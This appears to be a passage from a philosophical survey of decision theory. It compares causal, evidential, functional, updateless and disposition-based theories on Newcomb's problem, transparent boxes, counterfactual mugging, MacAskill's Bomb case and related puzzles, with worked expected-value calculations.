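Kenny Easwaran takes a third position, that rational character and rational action have separate standards, neither derived from the other. He thinks the rational character in Newcomb's problem is a one-boxer's, but the rational act is to take both boxes. The two answers come from setting different variables in the causal graph. When the predictor is good, a person with the rational character will act irrationally, so hardly anyone can meet both standards, which Easwaran calls a tragedy.

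His view has a parallel in the ethics of consequentialism, the family of theories on which everything depends on how good the consequences are. Consequentialists disagree about what to judge by its consequences:

| View in ethics | When an act is right | Counterpart at the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Act consequentialism | When no other available act has better consequences | Choose the act with the best effects, as in CDT |
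| Rule consequentialism | When it follows the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them | Accept the transfer principle |
| Global consequentialism | As in act consequentialism, but rules, motives and characters are right or wrong by their own consequences too | Easwaran's two standards |

Suppose a father can save either his own child or two strangers, and he saves his child because he loves her. An act consequentialist would say he did the wrong thing. A rule consequentialist would say he may have done the right thing, since the world probably goes better if parents put their children first. A global consequentialist can say that he had the best motive a father could have and that it led him to do something wrong. These two judgments are consistent because the motive and the act have different consequences.

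Critics accuse rule consequentialists of worshipping rules. If the point of a rule is to do good, they ask, why follow it when breaking it would do more good? They add that if one improves the rule by making an exception for every such case, it ends up requiring the same acts as act consequentialism. The first objection also applies to one-boxers, since a two-boxer will ask why anyone should give up $1,000 out of respect for a policy. The second has less force here. A disposition to take one box except when the prediction is over is much less valuable than one without the exception, because the predictor will detect the exception and leave the box empty. So the best disposition, however carefully refined, doesn't reduce to choosing the best act each time.

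Easwaran's position allows the verdicts that most people find hard to give up, that one-boxers are enviable and that a person gains nothing by leaving the $1,000. It also explains why one-boxers and two-boxers don't persuade each other by repeating their own calculations.

The woman at the boxes has to make a single choice, and it doesn't help her to hear that taking one box suits the better character while taking both is the better act. She needs to know which standard to follow. If the pluralist tells her that one of them takes priority, he seems to have a single standard after all.

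The pluralist's best reply is that she has asked about an act, so the standard for acts applies. She can't change on Tuesday what her character was on Monday, any more than the father can choose his feelings while his child is drowning. The pluralist therefore tells her to take both boxes. He adds that she may well have been irrational in another way, by not becoming a one-boxer when she had the chance, and that taking both boxes won't put this right.

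This gives her one answer, but Lewis would have given the same one. Easwaran judges character differently. Lewis can say that a one-boxing disposition would have been lucky or profitable to have, while Easwaran can call it rational and can criticise a lifelong two-boxer for more than bad luck.

The pluralist's reply is also harder to use for someone with the character he recommends. A committed one-boxer takes one box, which is a mistake by his standard for acts. But if she were someone who followed that standard at the last moment, the predictor would probably have known it and left the opaque box empty, so she has good reason to be glad that she doesn't follow it.

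## Acting on the best disposition after the prediction has been made

Suppose a woman first hears of Newcomb's problem on Tuesday, when somebody puts the two boxes in front of her, explains the rules and tells her that a machine scanned her brain on Monday. She has never resolved to be a one-boxer or practised sticking to plans, and no resolution she makes now can affect the scan.

Most of the theories discussed so far give her no reason to leave the $1,000. Burgess would tell her that she is in the late stage and should take both boxes. McClennen's resolute chooser leaves the money because she resolved to do so earlier. Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that resolute choice recommends the same act as causal decision theory (CDT) to someone who had no warning and so made no resolution. Gauthier's early view, in Greene's wording, is that if following a plan maximises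 expected utility at some time, the agent should later perform the acts in the plan. But the best plan on Sunday was to take one box and the best plan on Tuesday is to take both, and Gauthier doesn't specify which day counts.

To one-box rationally, she needs a theory on which a commitment she *would* have made can stand in for one she did make. Schwarz explains how people arrive at such theories. When he taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, the one-boxers mostly argued that committing to one-boxing would make it likely that the million was in the box. Few reasoned like evidential decision theorists. After some discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that their argument also supports taking one box when both boxes are transparent, although evidential decision theory (EDT) then recommends taking both.

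Their argument works for someone who can commit on Sunday, but applying it to the woman on Tuesday requires extending it. It would have been good for her to be bound in advance to one-box. More generally, it would be good to be someone who blindly makes the choices that successful agents make, whatever the situation. But she could also make those choices deliberately, by asking whether agents who do well are disposed to make them. This turns advice about what to be like into a rule for someone who is already looking at the boxes. Schwarz doesn't accept the rule himself.

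### Judging the act from an earlier moment

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher tries to repair Gauthier's view. On his theory, we should assess the rationality of dispositions to choose, and a rational act is one that the best disposition would produce. He compares dispositions from a "critical point" in the past, early enough for a person's disposition to affect how others treat her. For the woman with the boxes, this point is some time before Monday's scan. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, being a one-boxer from then on is worth $900,000 and being a two-boxer is worth $101,000. She should therefore take one box on Tuesday, even if she has never thought about her dispositions. Making the boxes transparent doesn't affect the comparison, because the critical point is still before the scan.

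Fisher doesn't think intuitions about cases give us a strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He argues instead that his theory better serves the purposes for which people use the idea of rationality. This may be true when we decide whom to trust or imitate. But we also use the idea to advise people who have to act now, and a two-boxer will say that CDT is better for that.

Meacham looks further back. He defines a decision problem as an agent's current degrees of belief, her utilities and the acts open to her. A comprehensive strategy assigns one available act to every decision problem. As Greene explains it, the "cohesive" decision theory that Meacham formulates tells her to follow the strategy with the highest cohesive expected utility:

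CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) × *u*(*w*)

The sum runs over all the ways the world might be. *u*(*w*) is how good world *w* is for her, and *ic*(*w* : *S*) is her initial credence in *w* on the supposition that she follows strategy *S*. Her initial credences are the degrees of belief she would have before getting any evidence. If she isn't sure what those would be, she averages over the possibilities.

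Meacham leaves open whether to read the supposition evidentially or causally. On the evidential reading, following a one-boxing strategy is good evidence that the predictor expected one-boxing, so the strategy is worth $900,000 in worlds where the agent meets the predictor. Her initial credences contain no information about Tuesday, so seeing a million dollars in a transparent box doesn't change that value.

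Greene thinks a good theory should recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion case, and he argues that neither the evidential nor the causal reading does both. On the evidential reading, a strategy of not smoking is evidence of good genes, so the theory recommends giving up a harmless pleasure. The causal reading avoids this, but it makes the woman's choice of boxes depend on the probability that she is located in time before the prediction, which is a very odd probability. A strategy can cause the million to be there only if she is, and without any evidence she can't tell whether she is.

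Let *h* be her initial credence that she is located before the prediction. With a 90% predictor, a one-boxing strategy gains her $799,000 if she is and costs her $1,000 if she isn't. She should one-box only if 799,000*h* > 1,000(1 − *h*), or *h* > 0.00125. For a nearly perfect predictor, Greene gives a threshold of 0.001. These thresholds are low, but an earlier prediction would lower *h*, and a smaller prize in the opaque box would raise the threshold. It is also hard to see what could make any value of *h* the right one.

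Wolfgang Spohn argues that even causal decision theorists should one-box. The usual causal calculation treats an act as uncaused. Spohn uses a "reflexive" model, in which the agent also represents the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause her to act. These make up her decision situation, which in Newcomb's problem causes both her act and the prediction. If she compares being in a situation that leads to one-boxing with being in one that leads to two-boxing, she has causal grounds to prefer the first.

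The difficulty is that she deliberates on Tuesday, after the scan. On Monday the scanner detected an earlier part of her mental life, which she can no longer change. Schwarz reads Spohn as advising people to bind themselves in advance, which doesn't help someone who failed to do so.

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett develops a related proposal as a decision procedure that AI systems might use. It keeps the causal notion of dependence but applies it to policies, and it doesn't let the agent use some of what she has observed. Barnett admits that this restriction is counterintuitive, but argues that it becomes a virtue when the agent needs to give others reliable assurances.

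### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) avoids choosing an earlier moment by using a kind of dependence that doesn't involve time. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048 and display 7336. Neither causes the other's answer, but anyone who sees one answer can be confident of the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two physical systems *subjunctively depends* on a function when both systems compute it.

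They treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends on its output both causally and subjunctively. But correlation alone isn't enough. Suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. Giving the scribe a green calculator would do nothing to the colour of the one in Tokyo.

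A good predictor has an accurate model of how the woman makes decisions, so in effect her decision procedure runs twice, once in the model and once in her head. FDT recommends choosing as follows:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E[*V* | *do*(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)]

*P* is her probabilities, *x* is what she has observed, and *V* is how well she does. *G* is a graph of logical and causal dependence. On the right-hand side, FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is a variable in her model of the world that stands for the output of the procedure she is running. She can suppose that it has a particular value without knowing its actual value. Under CDT, she supposes a change in her physical act, whereas under FDT she supposes a change in this output and in everything that subjunctively depends on it.

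In Newcomb's problem, Fiona, the FDT agent who refused to pay the blackmailer, considers each possible output of her decision procedure. If it outputs "one box", she takes one box and the predictor's model of her probably does too, so her expected payoff is $900,000. If it outputs "both boxes", the model probably does the same, and her expected payoff is $101,000. She therefore takes one box.

By this point Fiona is nearly certain that she will one-box and that the opaque box is probably full. Her reasoning still favors one-boxing, because to evaluate taking both boxes, she has to suppose that the procedure gives a different output, and in that case the predictor would probably have left the opaque box empty. She doesn't think that her choice sends a signal into the past.

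In the smoking lesion case, the gene doesn't contain a model of her decision procedure, so her graph has no arrow from the procedure's output to cancer, and FDT recommends smoking. FDT also differs from EDT in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and very accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter saying he sent it because exactly one of two things is true: either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. EDT recommends paying, because once she has the letter, paying would show that she has no termites. FDT recommends refusing, because her willingness to pay affects when she gets letters but not whether she has termites.

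### When the million is in plain view

When both boxes are transparent, the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the woman to leave the $1,000 when she sees both boxes full. Once she sees the million, EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes, because her choice can give her no further evidence about what they contain.

Fiona doesn't use what she sees to rule out the possibility that the box is empty. She uses it to identify which output she is setting, namely what her procedure recommends *on seeing a full box*. If *q* is the chance that she would take both boxes on seeing an empty one, her options are worth:

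- One box on seeing the million: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × *q* × $1,000 = $900,000 + $100*q*
- Both boxes on seeing the million: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × *q* × $1,000 = $100,100 + $900*q*

There is no point in leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box, so *q* should be 1. Leaving the $1,000 beside a full box is then worth $900,100 and taking it is worth $101,000, so Fiona leaves it. Her calculation gives weight to the possibility that the box is empty, although she can see that it is full.

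| Theory | What the agent compares | Opaque box | Transparent box, seen to be full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The effects of each act from now on | Both | Both |
| EDT | How good the news of each act would be | One | Both |
| Fisher's theory | Dispositions, from before the prediction | One | One |
| Cohesive theory, evidential reading | Strategies, before any evidence | One | One |
| Cohesive theory, causal reading | Strategies, before any evidence | Depends on *h* | Depends on *h* |
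| FDT | Outputs of her decision procedure | One | One |

Schwarz's students don't exactly fit any of the first three rows. They care about what a commitment would cause, so looking into the box doesn't change their answer. But the commitment they have in mind doesn't have to be one that anyone actually made.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use this case to argue that EDT handles information badly. An evidential decision theorist who couldn't see the contents would take one box, and people who do that usually get rich, so she would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor could foresee that she would wear it, she should be willing to pay nearly $799,000. It is strange for a perfect reasoner to pay so much to avoid learning a relevant fact. An FDT agent doesn't need the blindfold, because she would take one box with or without it.

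A causal decision theorist will reply that taking both boxes dominates, since it pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that what counts as dominance depends on how we imagine the alternatives. The causal version requires us to imagine that the agent's act changes while the output of her decision procedure stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If we let the prediction change with the output, two-boxing no longer pays more.

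This shows that dominance can't settle the dispute by itself, but it doesn't make the causal supposition incoherent. We can easily imagine Fiona's hand slipping so that she picks up both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. An FDT agent has to say that what would happen if her hand slipped is irrelevant to what she should decide.

### How to measure success

Greene offers a different argument for theories of this kind. He wants decision theorists to test their theories somewhat as pharmacists test medicines, by changing one thing and observing the results. In Newcomb's problem, varying the agent's act favours two-boxing, while varying the decision theory the agent uses favours one-boxing, as in the experiments that MacDermott and colleagues describe.

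Greene accepts both results. He prefers to test theories because, once we remove differences in ability, belief and luck, it would be odd if being rational were a further handicap. A "success-first" theory is one that does well on tests of this second kind.

The tests need rules because a decision problem describes what an agent believes, not what is true. Greene starts with the agent's beliefs, imagines a situation in which they are accurate, and works out the average result for agents who follow each theory. If the agent believes that the predictor is right 90% of the time, then it is right 90% of the time in the test. The agents in the test also have unlimited time and computing power, and nobody may reward or punish them for the theory they follow. If someone poisoned every patient who took a flu medicine, their deaths wouldn't show that the medicine was worse than a placebo. Newcomb's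 predictor is allowed because it responds only to what people will choose.

Here are the average results for three problems. In the smoking case, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Half of all people have the gene, and only they get cancer. The evidential decision theorist doesn't use the tickle defence.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $101,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
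| Transparent boxes | $101,000 | $101,000 | $900,100 |
| Smoking lesion | $501,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Total | $703,000 | $1,501,000 | $2,301,100 |

FDT does at least as well as the others in every row. Yudkowsky and Soares mean this kind of record when they claim that FDT outperforms its rivals.

But the totals depend on which problems we include. In Newcomb's Revenge, Schwarz's demon fills the opaque box for people it expects to two-box in the original problem. If it is right 90% of the time, agents who follow CDT get $901,000 on average and those who follow FDT get $101,000. An agent who faces each problem in the table once and meets the demon twice will get $2,505,000 with CDT and $2,503,100 with FDT. Greene's rules seem to allow this test, since the demon responds to predicted choices and not to theories. Yudkowsky and Soares can exclude it, because they restrict their claim to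 problems where the outcome depends only on how the agent acts, or would act, in that same problem, but an agent choosing a theory to live by can't ensure that she will face only such problems.

Cohesive decision theory does not need to exclude the demon, because it weights each problem by the agent's initial credence that she will face it. If she initially thought the demon and the predictor equally likely, a one-boxing strategy would gain her $799,000 with the predictor and lose her $800,000 with the demon, so on the evidential reading she should take both boxes.

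Greene suspects that no theory does best in every acceptable test. He holds that the rational act in a given problem is the one recommended by a theory that does best in the test built from that problem. In his 2013 dissertation, he defended "inceptive maximization", the view that people should follow the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning. In 2018, he found none of the earlier success-first theories entirely satisfactory and suggested that FDT might solve Meacham's problem about time.

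In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests that agents whose choices others can predict could also succeed by changing what they want instead of how they decide. If a twin cares about her duplicate's prison sentence as much as her own, on CDT she should cooperate. If someone would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer, on CDT he should refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem practically never arises in a world like ours. If he is right, people like us may do nearly as well with CDT and desires like these as with FDT, though this wouldn't help someone who does face Newcomb's problem.

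### Knowingly taking less

Suppose a woman has done something that would ruin her if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the woman is certain that she will never be in this situation again. According to FDT, she should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because she is already being blackmailed and avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He admits, however, that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

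The philosopher William MacAskill describes a case with higher stakes, called Bomb. A man must take one of two open boxes. If he takes the left box, a bomb inside it will burn him slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she expected him to take the right one. If she had expected him to take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. She made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion predictions. He is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict his behaviour again.

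FDT recommends the left box because it holds that he should consider what the output of his decision procedure would imply for both the prediction and the box he takes. If he is disposed to take the left box, he dies only if the predictor errs, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. If he is disposed to take the right box, he loses $100 every time. The disposition to take the left box is therefore better unless avoiding death is worth more than $10²⁶ ($100 × 10²⁴) to him. But he can see the bomb, so if he is going to take the left box, the predictor must have erred.

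Defenders of FDT reply that the story starts from an almost impossible event and leaves out the cases in which the same disposition saves him $100. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the transparent boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, 99 out of 100 people who would take both boxes on seeing the million will find the box empty instead. A person who imagines herself taking the extra $1,000 is therefore imagining a situation that people who would take it rarely face.

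Before the prediction, this is a good reason to want to be an FDT agent. It is less convincing as advice to the man looking at the bomb, since the $100 saved by people in other possible situations won't compensate him. Parfit's man with the coconut was also about to die because of a disposition that had served him well.

Bomb also makes it harder to accept one-boxing with transparent boxes while rejecting FDT's more extreme recommendations. The reasoning has the same form in both cases, even though giving up $1,000 feels harmless. Someone who would give up the $1,000 but refuse to burn to death has to explain why the probabilities of outcomes she can see didn't happen matter in one case and not in the other. Caring more about death than money doesn't explain it, because the calculation already includes that preference.

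### A father's choice

Schwarz's procreation example shows that FDT takes into account more than the effects of a person's own disposition. A man is deciding whether to have a child, knowing that a child would make his life miserable. He would still much rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children in this situation, his father would probably not have had him. Under FDT, he should therefore have a child. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents in this situation.

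A defender of FDT could answer that this comparison includes only people who exist. In a family that had always followed CDT, the father would have decided against having a child, so there would be no son. The son in Schwarz's story can do better by following CDT only because his father didn't follow it. But the son already exists, and nothing he decides will change that, so this reply will persuade only people who already accept FDT's reasoning about transparent boxes.

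Greene's approach gives a different answer from FDT in this case. When he tests a theory by its causal effects, he counts only effects from the moment the agent can adopt it. The son's theory can't affect whether his father had him, so a theory that recommends having a child only makes him miserable. Greene says that including events from before an agent's birth would test whatever produces the agent rather than the agent's rationality. A theory can therefore put success first and recommend leaving the $1,000 after Monday's scan without recommending that people try to secure their own births.

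### Whether there is a fact about the procedure

FDT requires an account of what else would be different if a decision procedure gave a different output. Since a procedure is a mathematical function, logic determines its output for a given input. If it actually outputs "one box", then its outputting "both boxes" is logically impossible, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to have a different sum.

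Schwarz doubts that anyone knows how to work out what would happen if FDT made a different recommendation. Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but they accept everything that follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. Reasoning like that, Fiona could conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the box would be empty, and also that it would be full. Schwarz also asks whether she should hold FDT's recommendations in other problems fixed while she imagines a change in this one. If she doesn't, she may choose an act here because of the advantages of a different act in another problem.

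Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they say that finding the structure of subjunctive dependence may be the largest open problem for FDT. But they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even if it turns out to be true. People also often notice when someone is predicting them, and can think about how their choices bear on what that person expects.

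Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, that the woman is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. This is possible, since such agents exist. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which an agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, and reply that she would still have to imagine every predictor of her actual function making different predictions. This reply seems too pessimistic for Monday's scan. A woman with a different disposition would have had a different brain scan, and we can work out what the predictor would have done without supposing anything impossible. The simpler supposition is less useful for twins who developed separately, because one twin could have had a different disposition without the other differing.

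MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about whether two systems are running the same procedure. Imagine a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if a minus sign means the same thing in both countries, but if the foreign convention is the reverse of ours, they compute the same function in different notation. The physical machine is the same in either case, so which function it computes seems to depend on how people interpret it.

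A defender of FDT can reply that it hardly matters whether we call the two functions the same. Anyone who knows what one calculator displays can work out what the other displays, and a predictor's model could represent one-boxing by a zero or a one without changing what is in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow dependence to come in degrees, so the model needn't be perfect.

But reliable translation can't be all that FDT requires, because a gene might be just as reliably correlated with smoking. MacAskill adds to this difficulty by imagining a brain condition that inclines people to one-box and, by a purely physical process, causes money to appear in the box. FDT treats this like the smoking lesion and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that an agent looks at the condition, infers that the person will one-box, and puts the money in. FDT seems to recommend taking one box,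 although the condition leads to the same act and the same money. There could also be any number of intermediate cases, in which the observer understands less and less of what they are looking at.

FDT could avoid the sudden change by treating both versions alike, on the grounds that an observer who only checks for a brain condition isn't modelling anybody's reasoning. The woman would then need to know how the predictor works before she could apply FDT, and the usual description of Newcomb's problem doesn't include that information.

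### A disposition or a new rule for acts

Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents can "adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly". But on Tuesday it is too late to acquire a disposition that the scanner could have found on Monday. A person can then only choose an act, using a rule that compares dispositions, strategies or outputs. Fisher's theory, cohesive decision theory and FDT therefore replace the choice to be a one-boxer with a new rule for choosing acts, and don't show that she can still make that choice.

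Fisher's rule relies on a version of the transfer principle that applies even to dispositions nobody adopted. On his view, the act is rational because it expresses the best disposition, so Parfit's counterexamples threaten the theory directly. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to the same principle when they argue that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had committed to it. But they rest their case mainly on how much FDT agents earn, and the FDT formula evaluates outputs without first ranking dispositions.

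The new rule removes one obstacle to adoption. An FDT agent, like someone who accepts Gauthier's theory, expects to see a reason to leave the $1,000, so the toxin argument doesn't rule out her sincerely intending to leave it. But she has to believe FDT first, and she can't believe it just to get the million.

Suppose the woman was a causal decision theorist on Monday, but on Tuesday morning somebody explains FDT to her and persuades her. If the scan was good enough to show how she would respond to the explanation, the predictor's model of her produced the same conclusion she has now reached, and FDT recommends taking one box. If the predictor modelled only the causal reasoning she was using on Monday, its prediction doesn't depend on the procedure she is running now. Her graph then has no arrow from that procedure to the million, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. Her conversion therefore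 gives her a reason to leave the $1,000 only if the predictor could have foreseen it on Monday.

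## How far back the policy should be chosen

Under both Fisher's theory and FDT, the woman at the boxes should leave the $1,000, roughly because it would have been good to commit beforehand to leaving it. But "beforehand" is vague. She should leave the money if she imagines committing on Sunday, but take it if she imagines committing on Tuesday, after Burgess's early stage has ended. She also has to decide what her imagined self knows. Most people who face Newcomb's problem had never heard of the predictor when it scanned them. So she has to imagine the commitment being made by someone who never existed, herself as she was on Sunday but with only some of the facts she learned on Tuesday.

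### A coin that has already landed

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines a completely honest machine that can predict what people will do. In a version of his case with a larger prize, the machine tells a woman that it has tossed a fair coin. On heads, the machine would have given her $1,000,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay it $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and the machine asks for its $100. Paying will bring her nothing, and she will never meet the machine again.

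Before the toss, her two policies are worth:

- Pay on tails: 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950
- Refuse on tails: $0

Now that she knows the coin landed tails, paying costs her $100 and refusing costs nothing. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) would both refuse at this point, although they would have agreed to pay if asked in advance.

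Whether she has good reason to commit to paying depends on what she knows about the coin, not on when it is tossed. If the coin had lain under a cup for a year, she would have had good reason to commit at any point in that year, since she still didn't know how it had landed. If a physicist had measured the machine's throwing arm and told her the coin was going to land tails, she would have had no reason to commit, even before the toss. Nesov adds that the coin is deterministic, so it was always going to land tails. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* therefore asks where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. The 0.5 can only describe what somebody didn't know, so anyone who uses it has to say whose ignorance they mean.

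### Choosing the policy first

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Someone who follows it chooses a whole policy using her prior, meaning the beliefs she starts with before making any observations. She then does whatever the policy assigns to the situation she is in. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, puts the rule in two steps. For every policy *f*, the agent first calculates

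EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

The sum runs over all possible histories *E*. *U*(*E*) is how good *E* is for the agent, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is how likely *E* is if the agent follows *f*. The agent finds the policy with the highest total, *f*\*. When it later observes *X*, it does *f*\*(*X*) without calculating anything further.

In the coin case, she assigns heads and tails a prior probability of one half each, so the best policy includes paying on tails. When she hears that the coin landed tails, she pays. A follower of CDT or EDT would first set the probability of heads to zero and then compare losing $100 with losing nothing.

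An updateless agent still uses evidence, despite the name, as an example from Dai shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores higher the more accurate its forecasts are. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 if the first ball was red. The agent can choose this policy before seeing any balls, and its forecasts will match those of someone who revises her beliefs in the usual way. UDT gives unusual advice only when what a person would do in one situation affects how well she does in another, as it does with the coin.

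### Whether to pay

One of Nesov's commenters argues for paying by slightly changing the story. In the new version, the machine tells her that it would have given her the prize, but it predicted that she would refuse to pay on tails. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays. Since she didn't know which visit she would get, she should want to be that sort of person. The commenter adds that anyone who wants to be that sort of person had better pay when asked. That last step is the transfer principle, so Parfit's case of the man with the coconut counts against it too.

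Another commenter gives a more everyday case. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left. A woman is out when the seller calls, so her neighbour buys one for her. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people will feel that she owes him the money, even though paying it gets her nothing. But the neighbour spent his own money for her benefit, whereas the machine has lost nothing and did her no favour. She will also want to stay friends with him, and he would probably have given her the winnings whether or not she would have repaid him for a losing ticket.

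According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would agree to pay if machines like this were a regular part of life. They would be right to pay if doing so today helped show the next machine that they would pay again. Over twenty tosses, someone known to pay could expect nearly $10 million. But this reason doesn't apply when the offer is made only once.

A symmetrical version of the game gives defenders of paying a better argument. Whichever way the coin lands, the machine asks her for $100, and it gives her $1,000,000 if she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. A reader makes this argument, with a smaller prize, in the comments on *Decision Theory is multifaceted*, an essay about how much decision problems leave unstated.

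| Policy | If heads | If tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $999,900 | $999,900 | $999,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only on tails | $1,000,000 | −$100 | $499,950 |

Someone who judges each payment by what it can still bring her will refuse whichever way the coin lands and always leave with nothing. The essay answers that after hearing "heads", she could refuse and still be someone who would have paid on tails, which would get her the full million. Its critic replies that this only works half the time. She would need to have been someone who refuses on heads but pays on tails all along, and if she refuses on heads because she has already seen the coin, she will refuse on tails for the same reason.

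The critic is right about the symmetrical game, a twin prisoner's dilemma in which the twin is the person she would have been if the coin had landed the other way. But in that game the person who pays ends up rich. In Nesov's game, only people whose coin landed tails ever face the choice, and each is $100 better off for refusing.

A person can therefore agree with everything defenders say about the policy and still keep her money. Someone who shares Kenny Easwaran's view that character and action have separate standards would naturally conclude that the payer has the better character but makes a mistake in handing over the $100. Refusing is easier to defend here than two-boxing is with an opaque box, because the person asked to pay knows exactly what each act will bring.

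*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that people find these recommendations absurd because they treat them as decision theory. It proposes the same acts, but on the grounds that one should cooperate with one's past self. This is appealing when the past self made a plan. But the woman with the coin had never heard of the machine, so she had made no plan, and it is hard to see how she could let down a past self who wanted nothing from her. She would have to cooperate with an imagined past self who knew about the machine.

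### Which predictors are likely

Anyone who chooses a policy in advance has to consider every predictor that might respond to it, including those she will never meet. One of Nesov's commenters invents a second machine, No-mega, which asks for nothing and gives the prize to people who *would have refused* to pay the first one. Let *p* be the chance that she meets No-mega, and suppose that she will otherwise meet Nesov's machine. With the $1,000,000 prize:

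- A policy of paying is worth $499,950(1 − *p*)
- A policy of refusing is worth $1,000,000*p*

She should be a payer only if *p* is just under one-third or less.

Another reader objected that No-mega stops mattering once the first machine has appeared, because the agent then knows which machine she has met. That is a good answer for most people, but a follower of UDT can't give it, because she has to weigh the two machines as they seemed before either appeared. Her best answer is that for every machine that secretly rewards refusers, there may be another that secretly rewards payers, so the two cancel out. That may be true, but she needs some reason to think the two kinds of machine are equally likely. Schwarz's opponents needed a similar reason when they dismissed the demon in Newcomb's Revenge.

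The same problem arises with the boxes. Suppose a predictor that is always right rewards one-boxers with probability *s* and otherwise rewards two-boxers. Its method looks the same in either case, and the woman can't tell which kind of predictor she faces. Then:

- One-boxing is worth $1,000,000*s*
- Two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − *s*)

One-boxing is the better policy only if *s* is greater than 50.05%. EDT recommends one-boxing in the ordinary problem when the predictor's accuracy is above the same threshold. The two match because an accurate predictor that rewards two-boxers fills exactly the same boxes as one that tries to reward one-boxers but always predicts wrongly. If the predictor is right only 90% of the time, the threshold for *s* rises slightly, to about 50.06%.

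In the usual story, she can tell which kind of predictor she faces because she knows that past one-boxers got rich. Under UDT, her policy can depend on anything she observes, so she can one-box when the record shows that one-boxers do well and two-box when it shows the reverse. But she can't protect herself from predictors elsewhere who reward her for what she would do here.

The 2024 essay *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* illustrates this with Lizard World. Before she knows anything, an agent thinks it equally likely that she will find herself on Earth or in a world run by lizards. The lizards admire people who act on the latest evidence, so they pay a reward to anyone whose policy is to refuse Nesov's machine. If the reward is large enough, then under UDT she should refuse the machine even on Earth, where she can see that there are no lizards.

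Refusing can be the better policy even if the lizards are unlikely to exist. Suppose their world has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and they reward refusal with $1 billion. Refusing is then worth $1,000,000 in advance, and paying is worth 0.999 × $499,950, or about $499,000. If an agent's prior includes many strange worlds, her ordinary choices may therefore depend on the strangest ones.

### Looking for the right starting point

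It matters a great deal, then, which beliefs she chooses her policy from. *Decision Theory is multifaceted* asks what it means to maximise expected value "from the start", and considers the moment of decision, a person's first conscious moment and the beginning of space-time. After all, everything we observe might be one outcome of a random process, like the coin. These are the main candidates and their advice:

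| Where she stands when choosing the policy | Boxes, after the scan | Coin, after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the scan or the toss | One box | Pay |
| At the start of her life | Depends on what a small child believes | Depends on what a small child believes |
| A prior with no personal information | One box, if *s* is above 50.05% | Pay, if there are few enough machines like No-mega |
| In the present, choosing only for future cases | Both boxes | Refuse |

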